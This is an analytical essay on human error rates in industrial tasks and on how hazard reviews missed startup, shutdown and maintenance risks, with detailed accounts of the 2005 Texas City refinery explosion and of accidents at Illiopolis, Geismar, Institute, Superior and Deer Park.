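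Estimated error probabilities rise quickly when analysts multiply the effects of several conditions. A task that is both wholly unfamiliar and under the greatest time pressure would have an error probability of 0.003 × 17 × 11, or 0.56. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a data report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that multiplying tends to overestimate combined effects and that adding the separate increases usually predicts them better. Adding them here gives 0.003 × (1 + 16 + 10), or 0.08, about one-seventh of the multiplied estimate.

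Some error rates come from counts, mostly in nuclear power, where researchers can divide the number of mistakes by the number of times people did the task. The table compares these rates with the estimates.

| Task | Chance of error | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Following a maintenance instruction, error of leaving out an item | 2 in 651 (0.3%) | Count from German nuclear plants |
| Diagnosing a fault in an anomalous scenario | 8 in 69 (12%) | Count from simulator training |
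| Carrying out an "extremely rarely performed" action | Up to 33% | Count from German nuclear plants |
| Moving a system to a new state by procedure | 0.3% | HEART: research and judgement |
| The same, wholly unfamiliar | 5% | HEART: research and judgement |
| One step of a routine task, in excellent conditions | 1% | Bridges and Collazo-Ramos: consultants' estimate |
| One task, in poor conditions | 10% | Bridges and Marshall: consultants' estimate |

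Xing and colleagues took the German counts from Preischl and Hellmich, who used the plants' event reports. The error rate in those counts ranges from 1 in 10,000 for simple actions that workers perform often to 1 in 3 for the rarest actions. This is the best evidence that lack of practice matters, though the highest rate probably rests on few attempts because workers seldom do such tasks. The counts may also be too low. Xing and colleagues warn that accident statistics leave out many errors because nothing reportable followed, and counts based on event reports probably omit such errors too.

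The multipliers in HEART are based partly on data and partly on judgment. Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable error data, then estimated a worst case for each condition. They kept 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, in some cases because they found no new evidence against them. Williams invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

Only Bridges's figures apply directly to process plants, but they have the least published evidence behind them. He and Collazo-Ramos present them as the values they have "found it best to use". To illustrate how such a rate arises, they describe how one of them left a laptop power cord behind in hotel rooms three times in about 2,000 stays, or roughly 1 in 700. In the 2026 paper, Bridges and colleagues rank expert judgement as the weakest way to validate an error rate and data from the site as the strongest.

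### Twenty tasks in a row

Even a small chance of error adds up over a long procedure. If p is the chance of a mistake in one task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 tasks is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A crew in good conditions (p = 0.01) would make at least one mistake in 18 per cent of startups, compared with 88 per cent for a crew in poor conditions (p = 0.1).

The tasks in a real startup are not independent, because the same tired crew does many of them using the same confusing procedure, so mistakes cluster in bad startups. Suppose half of all startups take place in good conditions, with p at 0.01, and half in poor ones, with p at 0.1. Putting the average p, 0.055, in the formula gives a 68 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The correct figure is 53 per cent, the average of 18 per cent in good conditions and 88 per cent in poor ones. Using the average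 p therefore overestimates the number of startups with a mistake and underestimates how many mistakes occur in the bad ones.

Clustering matters most when one mistake disables a safeguard and the next disables its backup. For example, an operator may have to reopen the isolation valves on two identical pressure sensors. If the chance of missing each valve were 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the operator would leave both shut once in 10,000 times. But Bridges and Collazo-Ramos estimate that someone who makes a mistake has up to a 50% chance of repeating it on a similar task immediately afterwards, so the operator could leave both shut as often as once in 200 times. A second person may not help much, because Bridges and Collazo-Ramos also say that two people who have worked together for more than three days should count as one person.

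The 88 per cent is not the chance of an accident, because many mistakes have no effect, such as opening a valve slightly too slowly, and operators or alarms catch many of the others. If even one in a hundred of these mistakes led to a major fire, serious accidents would be routine during refinery startups. But catching mistakes takes time. Bridges and colleagues want operators to have more than 10 minutes to correct a problem out in the plant, or more than five from the control room. Operators also have to notice the problem, which is harder when a mistake has no immediate effect. For example, a drain valve left open on an empty line does nothing until liquid arrives, possibly several hours later, after a shift change.

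## What happened at Texas City in March 2005?

On the morning of 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours with its outlet shut. They didn't notice, because the control room display showed the level slowly falling. The tower then overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The fullest account is the 2007 report by the CSB, which had the control system's records, tested the instruments and conducted 370 interviews. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), an interim report from seven weeks after the explosion, adds details about the crew.

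### The tower

The tower, called the raffinate splitter, was part of the refinery's isomerization unit, which made higher-octane ingredients for petrol. It separated raffinate, a mixture of fairly light hydrocarbons, by boiling. The lighter part rose as vapour, and the heavier part collected at the bottom as liquid. The tower was 170 feet tall and 12.5 feet across inside.

A heat exchanger and a furnace warmed the feed before it entered near the middle of the tower. Pumps drew liquid from the bottom and sent some of it through the same furnace and back into the tower to keep the contents boiling. The rest, the heavy raffinate, flowed through an outlet valve to storage tanks. On the way, it heated the incoming feed in the heat exchanger.

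Vapour left the top of the tower through a pipe that ran 148 feet down the outside. Three relief valves at the lower end opened at 40, 41 and 42 pounds per square inch (psi). They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch liquid while vapour escaped from a stack more than 110 feet high. The stack opened into the air, whereas most refineries send such releases to a flare, which burns them. The drum and stack together held about 22,800 gallons, roughly a seventh of the tower's capacity.

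The level transmitter, which sent readings to the control room, could measure the liquid level only between about four feet (0 per cent) and nine feet (100 per cent) from the bottom of the tower. The operators had no instrument that could measure the level in the 160 feet above that.

### Five faulty instruments

Operators had shut the splitter down for maintenance on 21 February. During the turnaround, a crew replaced leaking valves that had prevented isolation of the level transmitter for repair. Supervisors then postponed the repair until after the startup because they thought too little time was left in the schedule.

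On 22 March, technicians began the required checks of alarms and instruments. A supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up, then initialled the procedure to indicate that the checks were complete. A trainee, at his supervisor's direction, initialled the steps confirming that there were enough staff and that any unsafe conditions had been corrected.

The CSB identified five instruments that didn't work properly the next day. Staff had reported problems with all five before the startup.

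| Instrument | Purpose | Fault | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Show the level at the bottom of the tower | Calibration didn't match the liquid | Operators had reported inaccurate readings |
| Second high-level alarm | Give a separate warning at 7.9 feet | Worn, misaligned parts jammed | Staff reported it several times in two years; maintenance workers said nobody had finished the repairs, though records showed the jobs as closed |
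| Sight glass | Let someone at the tower see the level | Dirt on the inside | Unreadable for years |
| Vent valve | Release nitrogen and other gases during startup | Often failed to open | Failed on 26 February and 22 March, but nobody ordered a repair |
| Blowdown drum alarm | Warn that the drum was filling | Hole in the float | Recurring problems; technicians tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, so the test couldn't detect the hole |

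The vent valve probably mattered least. Because it didn't work, operators released gas through a hand-operated valve that led directly to the blowdown drum. But BP found that this was already their usual practice, so they might have done the same with a working vent valve.

### The night shift and the handover

At 2:15 a.m. on 23 March, the night lead operator began filling the tower from a small control room beside the unit. The first high-level alarm sounded at 3:09, when the level reached 7.6 feet. The second, set for 7.9 feet, did not sound, and nobody noticed. The operator kept filling until the display read 99 per cent, although the procedure called for 50. Operators usually did this because the level tended to swing during startups, and if it fell too far, the furnace would lose its flow of liquid and shut down. That reading should have meant a level of just under nine feet, but the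 level was about 13 feet.

He then stopped the feed and left the outlet shut, so that the day shift could continue the startup. The written procedure gave no instructions for stopping halfway. He didn't mark any steps as complete, and he left shortly before 5 a.m., about an hour before his shift ended.

The day board operator, who would run the startup from screens in the central control room, never spoke to the person who had filled the tower. He spoke to the night board operator, who had been running two other units, and he read the log: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." "Pack" was refinery slang for filling equipment with liquid. The entry didn't give the level or list the equipment that had been filled. The day board operator took it to mean that only the tower contained liquid, but the night shift had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers. Pumping liquid from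 the tower into empty pipes and exchangers would have lowered the tower's level, so he had a reason to expect a falling reading.

The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and received no handover. At a meeting that morning, the shift director and others had agreed not to start the splitter, because they believed the storage tanks were full. Nobody passed this on to the crew, and the supervisor told them to go ahead.

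A second misunderstanding then left the outlet closed. The day lead operator gave the routing instructions by phone and radio. He believed he had said that the light raffinate couldn't go to its usual tank and should be combined with the heavy raffinate. The board operator believed he had been told to keep the heavy raffinate out of storage. Nobody wrote the instruction down. The outside operators set their valves to combine the two streams, while the board operator kept the outlet closed.

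The crew also had two different procedures. According to BP, the outside operators had the procedure for startup after a turnaround, while the board operator had printed the one for startup after a temporary outage and hardly referred to it.

### The restart

At 9:40 a.m. the board operator opened the outlet for three minutes, then closed it. The flow meter continued to show more than 4,000 barrels a day leaving the tower, though little or nothing was. BP thought the meter had a zero error, meaning it showed a flow when there was none. The five faults in the table do not include this false reading.

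Feed resumed at 9:51, at about 20,000 barrels a day, and operators lit the first two furnace burners four minutes later. At 10:47 the supervisor left because of a family emergency. No experienced supervisor replaced him, although company guidelines called for one during a startup. BP found that the crew thought an operator in a temporary senior role was in charge. The absent supervisor and the area superintendent thought a supervisor from a neighbouring unit was in charge, but that supervisor denied it. The superintendent, who was standing in for someone else, didn't know that the splitter was starting up.

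The board operator was controlling three units, which by BP's assessment took up 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when all were running steadily. He was on his 29th consecutive day of 12-hour shifts and sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB estimated that he had lost 43.5 hours of sleep over that period and concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the crew's judgement. That is a reasonable inference from their hours, but we can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of the false readings, which would have misled a rested operator too.

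### Why the reading fell while the tower filled

The transmitter contained a displacer, a solid body hanging in a chamber connected to the tower. Liquid rising around the displacer supports part of its weight, and the instrument converts the loss of weight into a level reading. Once the liquid covers the displacer completely, the upward force depends only on the liquid's density, not on how high the liquid rises above it.

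Liquid becomes less dense as it warms. It therefore supports less of the displacer's weight, and the instrument interprets the change as a falling level. In tests after the accident, the CSB found that the submerged transmitter would read 100 per cent in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. For another liquid, the reading would be roughly:

100 × specific gravity ÷ 0.705

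Cold raffinate had a specific gravity of about 0.67, which gives a reading of 95 per cent, close to the 97 per cent on the display at the restart. At 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed, the specific gravity was about 0.55, which gives 78 per cent, the figure on the display at 1:04 p.m. For more than three hours, the reading had followed the temperature at the bottom of the tower, not the level. The instrument's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process and held a different liquid.

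Correct calibration would not have revealed the overfill. The reading would have stayed near 100 per cent, because the transmitter couldn't measure anything higher, and operators were used to such readings. But the board operator would not have seen a falling reading that matched his expectations.

The second high-level alarm should have sounded during the night and stayed on. The board operator took its silence as further evidence that the level had dropped, although neither his procedure nor his training specified the level at which it should sound. A working alarm would have removed that false reassurance, but he might have ignored it. The first alarm, set at 72 per cent, stayed on for ten hours because the reading never fell that low, and it didn't prompt anyone to stop.

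BP argued that following the procedure, even though it was out of date, would have prevented the accident. Physically, this is probably right. The procedure required the outlet valve to be in automatic mode, with a target of 50 per cent. Since the reading stayed well above 50, the controller would have opened the valve and let liquid out, even though the transmitter was faulty. But following the procedure would have sent heavy raffinate to storage, which the board operator thought he had been told not to do.

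### What the crew could have calculated

The crew could have estimated the level without using the transmitter, by comparing how much liquid had gone in with how much had come out. Engineers call this a material balance:

level = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ volume per foot of height

The tower held about 918 gallons per foot of height. A barrel is 42 gallons, so 20,000 barrels a day is 35,000 gallons an hour, enough to raise the level 38 feet an hour with the outlet shut. At that rate, the liquid would rise through the transmitter's five-foot span in eight minutes.

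About 110,000 gallons entered the tower between 9:51 a.m. and 12:59 p.m., when liquid began to leave, enough to raise the level by 119 feet. Adding the nine feet displayed at the restart gives 128 feet, and adding the true starting level of 13 feet gives about 133. The table uses the true starting level, so the crew's own estimates would have been about four feet lower.

| Time | Level on the display | Estimate from the feed rate | Level calculated by the CSB |
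|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 89 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 122 feet | 140 feet |

The estimate is too low mainly because it ignores that the liquid expanded as it warmed. It also uses a single rounded feed rate, whereas the CSB used the recorded flows. But the difference between 122 and 140 feet would not have mattered to a crew deciding whether to stop the feed.

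The false outflow reading would not have hidden the problem either. Even after subtracting 4,100 barrels a day, the crew would have estimated a level of about 104 feet by 12:59. There was also nowhere else for so much liquid to go. Pipes and heat exchangers might have held some of it, but 110,000 gallons was more than two-thirds of the tower's capacity. Any that boiled off at the top would have condensed and collected in the reflux drum, but BP reported that the drum's level reading remained at zero and that operators who checked its gauge found only vapour.

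Another clue was that by 11:30 the temperature about halfway up the tower matched that of the incoming feed, which suggested that liquid had reached that height. But only someone looking for an overfill would have recognized the significance.

The arithmetic is simple, but the control system didn't do it and showed the flows in and out on separate screens. The procedure didn't include the calculation or explain how to do it, and BP's training hadn't covered it properly. The operator also had little reason to try it while the display showed a plausible level.

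### Opening the outlet

By 12:41 p.m. the pressure at the top of the tower had reached 33 psi, because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen trapped above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups. They opened the hand-operated valve to the blowdown drum, which brought the pressure below 22 psi, and reduced the fuel to the furnace.

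The board operator was also concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving. He opened the outlet in several stages, starting at 12:42, but no liquid flowed until 12:59. By 1:04 liquid was leaving at 27,500 barrels a day, faster than it was entering. The true level was then 158 feet, while the display showed 7.9 feet.

Draining an overfull tower is normally the right thing to do. Here it also sent heat back into the tower, in four steps:

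1. Liquid at about 300°F left the bottom and passed through the heat exchanger, where it warmed the incoming feed. According to BP, the feed temperature after the exchanger rose from 126°F at 1:01 to 260°F by 1:10.
2. The hot feed entered the middle of the tower and warmed the liquid above it, which expanded.
3. Until then, vapour bubbles from the bottom had condensed when they met the cold liquid higher up. As that liquid warmed, the bubbles lasted longer and took up more space. Releasing gas at 12:41 had made this worse, because liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower.
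4. The swelling contents pushed the remaining cold liquid at the top into the overhead pipe.

The tower therefore overflowed while the amount of liquid in it was falling. The CSB calculated that by 1:13 the liquid would have stood at 143 feet if cold, and that thermal expansion raised it to 161 feet. That left less than four feet of space, and vaporising less than 0.1 per cent of the liquid was enough to fill it.

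Feed continued to enter the tower throughout. Stopping it before opening the outlet would probably have been safer, because no feed would have carried heat back into the tower as it drained. But the crew was trying to solve a pressure problem. When the absent supervisor phoned shortly after 1 p.m., he suggested opening another vent, and nobody discussed the liquid level.

### From the relief valves to the explosion

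At about 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower and filled the pipe running down the outside. The 148-foot column of cold raffinate in the pipe exerted about 43 psi at its base. This added to the 21 psi already in the tower and brought the pressure at the relief valves to 64 psi, well above their opening pressures. All three valves opened within 18 seconds.

The board operator saw the pressure jump but noticed that the blowdown drum's alarm hadn't sounded. He concluded that gas was still trapped in the tower and kept trying to lower the pressure. In fact, about 51,900 gallons of liquid flowed through the relief valves in six minutes. According to the CSB, about 32,100 gallons filled the drum, its stack and the connecting pipes, while 12,200 drained into the sewer. The other 7,600 came out of the top of the stack in what witnesses described as a geyser about 20 feet high.

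A working drum alarm could not have prevented the release, but it might have saved lives. Liquid began to enter the drum 46 seconds after the first relief valve opened, so the alarm could have given about five minutes' warning. Instead, the crew learned of the overflow by radio less than a minute before the explosion, and nobody had time to sound the evacuation alarm.

The liquid broke into droplets as it fell and evaporated into a flammable cloud. The cloud exploded at 1:20 p.m., most likely ignited by a diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum. Of the 180 people injured, 66 needed more than first aid or had to miss work or change their duties.

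All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. Twelve were in one large trailer, where people were gathering for a meeting. The trailers were there for a turnaround on another unit, and none of the contractors nearby was needed for the startup. BP found that nobody had told them it was happening.

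## What had been reviewed before other accidents?

After accidents at several other plants, investigators looked at which hazards the companies had reviewed beforehand. Sometimes nobody had examined the operation that went wrong. In several cases, a review team had discussed the hazard years earlier but either relied on a weak safeguard or made a recommendation that the company never properly carried out. The best-documented examples are a plastics works in Illinois, an olefins plant in Louisiana and an insecticide plant in West Virginia.

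### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

The Formosa Plastics works at Illiopolis, Illinois, made PVC in batches. Operators filled a reactor with vinyl chloride, a flammable and carcinogenic gas kept liquid under pressure, and heated it until it turned into PVC. They then emptied and cleaned the reactor. According to the CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), the cleaner opened a hatch at the top, washed down the walls, then went to the lower level and opened two valves at the bottom to drain the water.

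At about 10:30 p.m. on 23 April 2004, a worker cleaning reactor D306 apparently went to the bottom of the wrong reactor, D310, which stood in the same position in another group of four. D310 held a batch in progress at about 70 psi, and an automatic safety interlock kept its bottom valve shut whenever the pressure was above 10 psi. The worker probably thought the valve was faulty. He connected an emergency air hose that bypassed the interlock, and the reactor emptied into the building. About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped and exploded within five minutes, killing five people and seriously injuring three. The worker was among the dead, so the CSB inferred his actions from the positions of the valves and hoses.

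Borden Chemical, which owned the plant until 2002, had added the hose so that operators could bypass the interlock in an emergency. If a reaction was overheating and nothing else had worked, they were to connect the reactor to an empty one, which would lower the pressure and avoid a release that Borden would have to report. Operators needed a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but the supervisor didn't have to be present, and anyone could reach the hose.

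Borden carried out two hazard studies of this part of the plant, neither of which covered reactor cleaning. In 1992, a team analysed the emergency transfer procedure and recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass in person and that Borden replace the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but neither was done. In 1999, a team updating the study discussed an earlier incident in which someone had transferred the contents of a working reactor by mistake. The team recognised that a repeat could cause a fire, injuries and harm outside the plant, but it accepted the interlock, procedures and training as sufficient protection.

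Of the accidents described here, this one comes closest to involving a procedure that a team had already reviewed. The match is inexact because the 1992 team analysed an emergency procedure, whereas the worker was cleaning. The fire also destroyed much of the team's paperwork, including any proof that it had worked step by step. But the team had criticised the hose that the worker used, and on the surviving evidence, the company didn't act on that criticism.

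The CSB argues that a formal study of the cleaning procedure might have shown that a worker could go to the wrong reactor, and might have led Borden to fit key locks. A competent team would very probably have found this error, because the guide word "other than" covers operating the wrong device, and workers at PVC plants had been emptying the wrong reactor since at least 1961, when the mistake killed four people in Japan. By 1992, the CCPS guidelines on hazard reviews included a worked example from a PVC plant.

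It is less certain that the team would have asked for locks. It could have listed the interlock as the safeguard and stopped there, as the 1999 team did. To go further, it would have had to ask what a worker does when a valve won't open. Workers on the lower level didn't normally carry radios, so they had to climb the stairs to check the state of a reactor, while the hose was nearby. Layer of protection analysis is a stricter method that counts only safeguards that work independently of one another. The CSB thinks it would probably have rejected an interlock that was so easy to bypass.

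Locks can also fail to prevent a release. By May 2005, Formosa's plant in Delaware City had put two locks on each bottom valve. The cleaner held one key and the control room operator held the other. The control room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, as the policy required. The cleaner then went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks and transferred a live batch, releasing about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second key was meant to involve a second person, but the control room operator never saw which reactor the cleaner was about to open.

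Illiopolis also had two recent warnings. In June 2003, a cleaner at Formosa's Baton Rouge plant opened the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which didn't ignite. Managers at Illiopolis heard about it but took no action, because the valve at Baton Rouge had no interlock and theirs did. Then, in February 2004, an operator at Illiopolis used the hose without permission and transferred a live batch. The company's investigators called for a new bypass design by 1 April. Staff met several times but couldn't agree on one, and the explosion happened 22 days after the deadline.

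A change in staffing had meanwhile weakened the protection that the 1999 team accepted. Under Borden, each area had a group leader who knew when a bypass was appropriate and was usually nearby. Formosa abolished the post on the day it took over and left one shift supervisor responsible for the whole plant. It did not formally analyze the change.

Workers cleaned the reactor after every batch, but both studies left this task out. A plant therefore can't assume that its reviews cover a task just because people do it every day.

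### Six reviews at Geismar

The spare heat exchanger that burst at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, was one of two reboilers that heated a column separating propylene from propane. Hot water ran through tubes inside each reboiler, and propane surrounded the tubes. Originally, both reboilers ran together with no valves between them and the column, so the relief valve on top of the column protected all three. But the water left deposits in the tubes, and the plant had to stop the column to clean them. In 2001, Williams fitted valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was idle. When shut, those valves also cut the idle reboiler off from the relief valve.

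On the morning of 13 June 2013, the water flow was falling, and an operations supervisor went out to find the cause. According to the CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), he suspected deposits in the running reboiler and wanted to discuss switching to the spare, but the operations manager wasn't available. He went back to the unit and, at 8:33, probably opened the hot water valves on the spare.

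The spare had stood idle for 16 months and should have contained only nitrogen, but liquid propane had entered it, perhaps through a leaking valve. The liquid expanded as it warmed until it filled the shell, and the shell burst about three minutes later. The CSB estimates that the pressure reached at least 674 psi in a vessel rated for 300. The explosion and fire killed two employees, and 167 people reported injuries.

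The CSB couldn't establish why the supervisor opened the valves. Blockages were a familiar problem, but Williams had no procedure for finding out which exchanger was blocked. Nobody had analysed the hazards of that morning's job. But six earlier reviews had dealt with the reboilers or their new valves.

| Date | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | Pre-startup safety review | Reviewers left blank the questions about hazard analysis, operator training and pressure relief |
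| March–April 2001 | Management of change review | Reviewers decided that existing procedures were adequate and that the valves didn't need a PHA |
| 2001 | PHA | The team considered what would happen if the valves were wrongly shut, but expected only a minor process upset |
| 2006 | PHA | The team saw that the reboilers might lack pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one valve on each |
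| 2008 | Relief valve study by an engineering firm | The firm's engineer found the same problem and emailed Williams about it; Williams relied on its plan from 2006 |
| 2011 | PHA | The team listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard and rated overpressure "improbable" |

The management of change review began ten days after the shutdown ended, when the plant was already running with the new valves. The reviewers considered the site's general 1996 procedure for starting reboilers adequate. It was written for reboilers with the process fluid inside the tubes, but in these reboilers the fluid was outside them. An operator who followed the procedure could have heated propane that was still shut in.

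The 2006 recommendation went wrong because the contractor who led the study mistakenly believed that both reboilers ran all the time. Locking a valve open is a natural solution for equipment in constant use, but on a spare it would have meant leaving the vessel connected to the process and full of propane, which would have seemed strange to the staff. They locked open a valve on the running reboiler only, and in January 2010 Williams recorded the recommendation as complete. The CSB thinks the strangeness of the request probably contributed to the mistake.

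The 2011 team trusted that record, and nobody went to look at the valves. The team noticed that the drawings showed no locks and asked for a correction. In May 2012, 13 months before the explosion, the employee responsible for engineering records saw that the plant's list required a lock only on the reboiler in service, and added a note to the drawing saying so. The drawing was now accurate, but the arrangement it described was unsafe. Williams closed the second recommendation as well.

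Clarke presents Geismar as an example of hazard studies that concentrate on steady running, and argues that an analysis of the switching task would have identified the danger of trapping propane. It probably would have, but the 2006 team and the 2008 engineer had found that danger without one. A step-by-step review of switching from one reboiler to the other would have been more useful for showing the team that the two did not run at the same time. The team could then have recommended something that suited a spare reboiler.

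The type of recommendation also mattered. Locking a valve open works only if people do it and keep the valve locked. CCPS suggests assuming that such a measure will fail 1 time in 10, compared with 1 in 100 for a relief valve. The CSB points out that a relief valve on each reboiler would also have been harder to install wrongly. Williams fitted them after the accident.

### Assumptions about operators at Bayer CropScience

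In Institute, West Virginia, Bayer CropScience made an insecticide called methomyl. The process left a liquid waste that normally contained about 22 per cent methomyl, which Bayer had to destroy before it could burn the liquid as fuel. It did this in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater. Starting the treater safely depended on doing three things in order:

1. Fill the vessel about a third full with clean solvent.
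2. Circulate the solvent and heat it to about 135°C.
3. Feed in the waste slowly, so that the methomyl breaks down as it arrives and releases only a little heat at a time.

If the waste goes into a cold vessel, the methomyl builds up instead. When the temperature rises, it all breaks down at once, and the heat released speeds up the reaction further. The plant's original designers had concluded that no relief system could save the vessel if the concentration rose above the design limit. Safety therefore depended on doing the steps in the right order and on interlocks that kept the feed valve shut until conditions were right.

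In August 2008, Bayer restarted the unit after a long outage, with a new treater and a new control system. The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes a crew struggling with one fault after another. The wrong mixture of solvents upstream kept the methomyl dissolved when it should have crystallised. Operators found no crystals in the centrifuge and concluded that the unit hadn't made any methomyl, but the waste now contained up to 40 per cent methomyl. Nobody read the laboratory results that pointed to the problem.

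At about 4 a.m. on 28 August, an operator began feeding this waste into the nearly empty, unheated treater. The night crew didn't tell the day crew that feeding had begun. By evening the vessel was nearly a third full, at less than half its proper temperature in Celsius, and the contents had started to generate their own heat. When the pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m., the board operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault with the old treater, and sent two colleagues to check. The vessel exploded eight minutes later and killed them both. Six firefighters and two contractors were treated for possible exposure to toxic chemicals, and officials advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

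Two of the interlocks should have stopped the feed, one because the vessel was cold and the other because nothing was circulating. Operators had bypassed the first, and programmers working on the new control system had left the second bypassed. The treater's heater often couldn't bring the solvent up to the required temperature, so some operators had long been in the habit of overriding the interlocks when it was about five degrees short and letting the reaction supply the remaining heat. This had apparently worked on earlier startups, when the vessel was almost hot enough.

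Bayer's hazard studies assumed that the interlocks would be on. In 1994, a team considered the possibility of too much methomyl reaching the treater and decided that the interlocks were adequate. It didn't consider operator errors, startup or shutdown. In 2005, a HAZOP team considered a runaway reaction in the treater, but assumed that operators would follow the procedure and that the temperature interlock would work. It classed excess methomyl further upstream as a matter of product quality, although the operating procedure contained a warning about a runaway reaction. The team also noticed that operators could change alarm settings and control programs without authorisation, but made no recommendation about this.

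The CSB blames this partly on haste. The team met for about six hours a day over 12 days to cover 37 sections of plant, or less than two hours per section, including the risk assessment. Most of the operators on the team came for only a few hours. Their absence may have mattered more than the lack of time, because they were the people most likely to know about the weak heater and the bypassed interlocks, and engineers meeting for longer without them could easily have repeated the same assumption.

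The CSB says the team should have gone through critical procedures step by step, as CCPS guidance recommends. That would have raised the possibility of feeding waste before heating the solvent, but the team might again have answered that an interlock prevents it. The review would have helped only if someone taking part had said that operators routinely switched the interlock off.

Bayer had another opportunity in 2008, when it reviewed the changes before the restart. The CSB's safety digest says that standard pre-startup practices "were not applied" to the new control system, but its full report describes a review that was done badly. Reviewers ticked a box to confirm that the operating procedures covered the changes, though the procedure was an unsigned draft without instructions for the new system. They also missed that one valve had not been installed and another was broken, and the CSB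 found that both faults contributed directly to the excess methomyl. They noticed that the startup lacked enough technical support and assigned two people to arrange it, but set no deadline.

The new system also changed some measurements from percentages to pounds or gallons, and operators taped conversion charts to the console. One operator told investigators that they had been "pretty much guessing" how much solvent to feed. Managers had considered formal training unnecessary because the same operators already used the system on a neighbouring unit.

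### Studies that concentrated on normal running

The simplest gap is a hazard review that leaves out startup and shutdown, as happened at Ashland Oil's refinery in Catlettsburg, Kentucky, before the fatal furnace explosion described earlier. According to Bridges and Marshall, the state cited Ashland for a hazard analysis of the unit that "only evaluated the hazards associated with normal mode of operation". As part of the settlement, Ashland rewrote all its procedures and redid all its hazard analyses to cover deviations from each step in non-continuous operations. The omission clearly broke the rules, but we can't be sure that it caused the death. The crew had bypassed existing shutdown features and might also have bypassed any that a review added.

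A similar gap contributed to a much larger accident 25 years later. On 26 April 2018, Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, was shutting down its fluid catalytic cracking unit for a turnaround. The unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products over a hot powdered catalyst in one vessel and uses air to burn deposits off the catalyst in another. The CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* explains that because the two vessels are connected, operators must keep the air away from the hydrocarbons in every mode of operation. During the shutdown, air passed from the second vessel to the first and formed an explosive mixture in equipment downstream.

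Two vessels exploded and threw metal fragments up to 1,200 feet. One piece punctured a tank, and about 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt poured out and caught fire two hours later. The CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) reports that 36 workers sought medical attention, the city evacuated 2,507 residents, and the damage came to about $550 million. None of the insurers' 100 large losses happened during a planned shutdown, but Husky's did, and it was 11 times their threshold. Planned shutdowns can therefore cause losses on this scale, even if they rarely do.

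In a public presentation, the CSB (2023) said that the refinery's hazard analysis method had missed some of the hazards of transient operation. The refinery had also changed how it vented the unit during shutdown, without recognising that this made oxygen more likely to accumulate inside the equipment. The procedure contradicted guidance from the company that licensed the technology.

Adding "shutdown" to the list of topics might not have been enough. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reports the finding that employees at Superior didn't adequately understand the hazards of shutting down the unit. A team drawn from those employees could have gone through every step and still missed the path the air would take. The information existed outside the refinery. A similar unit in Torrance, California, had exploded in 2015, and the investigators published their final report less than a year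 before the accident at Superior.

The CSB's digest describes a related gap at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001. A tank there received partly reacted plastic during startups and shutdowns. After a failed startup, it held an unusually large amount, which decomposed, foamed up and solidified in the vent line, trapping gas that built up pressure. When workers began to open the tank about 12 hours later, the cover blew off and hot plastic killed three of them. The investigators found the hazard analyses of the tank inadequate. The tank was little used in steady production, so a team thinking about normal running would probably have spent little time on it.

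### Maintenance and idle equipment

Plants usually control individual maintenance jobs through work permits, which authorise a crew to do the work and list the precautions. A permit is a kind of hazard review, but it is much shorter than a PHA, and its writers often have only a few hours. One such permit preceded the release of hydrogen sulfide, a highly toxic gas, at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, on 10 October 2024.

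A unit at the PEMEX Deer Park refinery had two identical sets of equipment side by side, one shut down for maintenance and the other running. Contract workers were supposed to open a flange, a bolted joint, on an empty pipe. Instead, they opened an identical one five feet away on a pipe full of pressurized hydrogen sulfide. According to the CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026), about 27,000 pounds of gas escaped over nearly an hour. The gas killed one of the workers and a contractor in the neighbouring unit, and 13 others went to medical facilities for evaluation.

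Operators had marked the correct flange with a tag, but hung it on a railing above, where the crew didn't see it. The crew looked instead for a flange whose locking device was undone, a sign they knew from other parts of the refinery. They had also just moved from a unit that was completely shut down and emptied, and didn't know that the new one was partly running.

The permit covered several jobs with different hazards. It included an instruction to stop and fetch an operator before opening any hydrogen sulfide pipe, but the crew overlooked it. An operator at the flange would probably have prevented the mistake. The permit didn't account for the many contractors working downwind in the neighbouring unit, where maintenance had put most of the permanent gas detectors out of service. This omission is the clearer failure of review, because the hazard depended on two jobs happening at once, and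 a check of either job alone could miss it.

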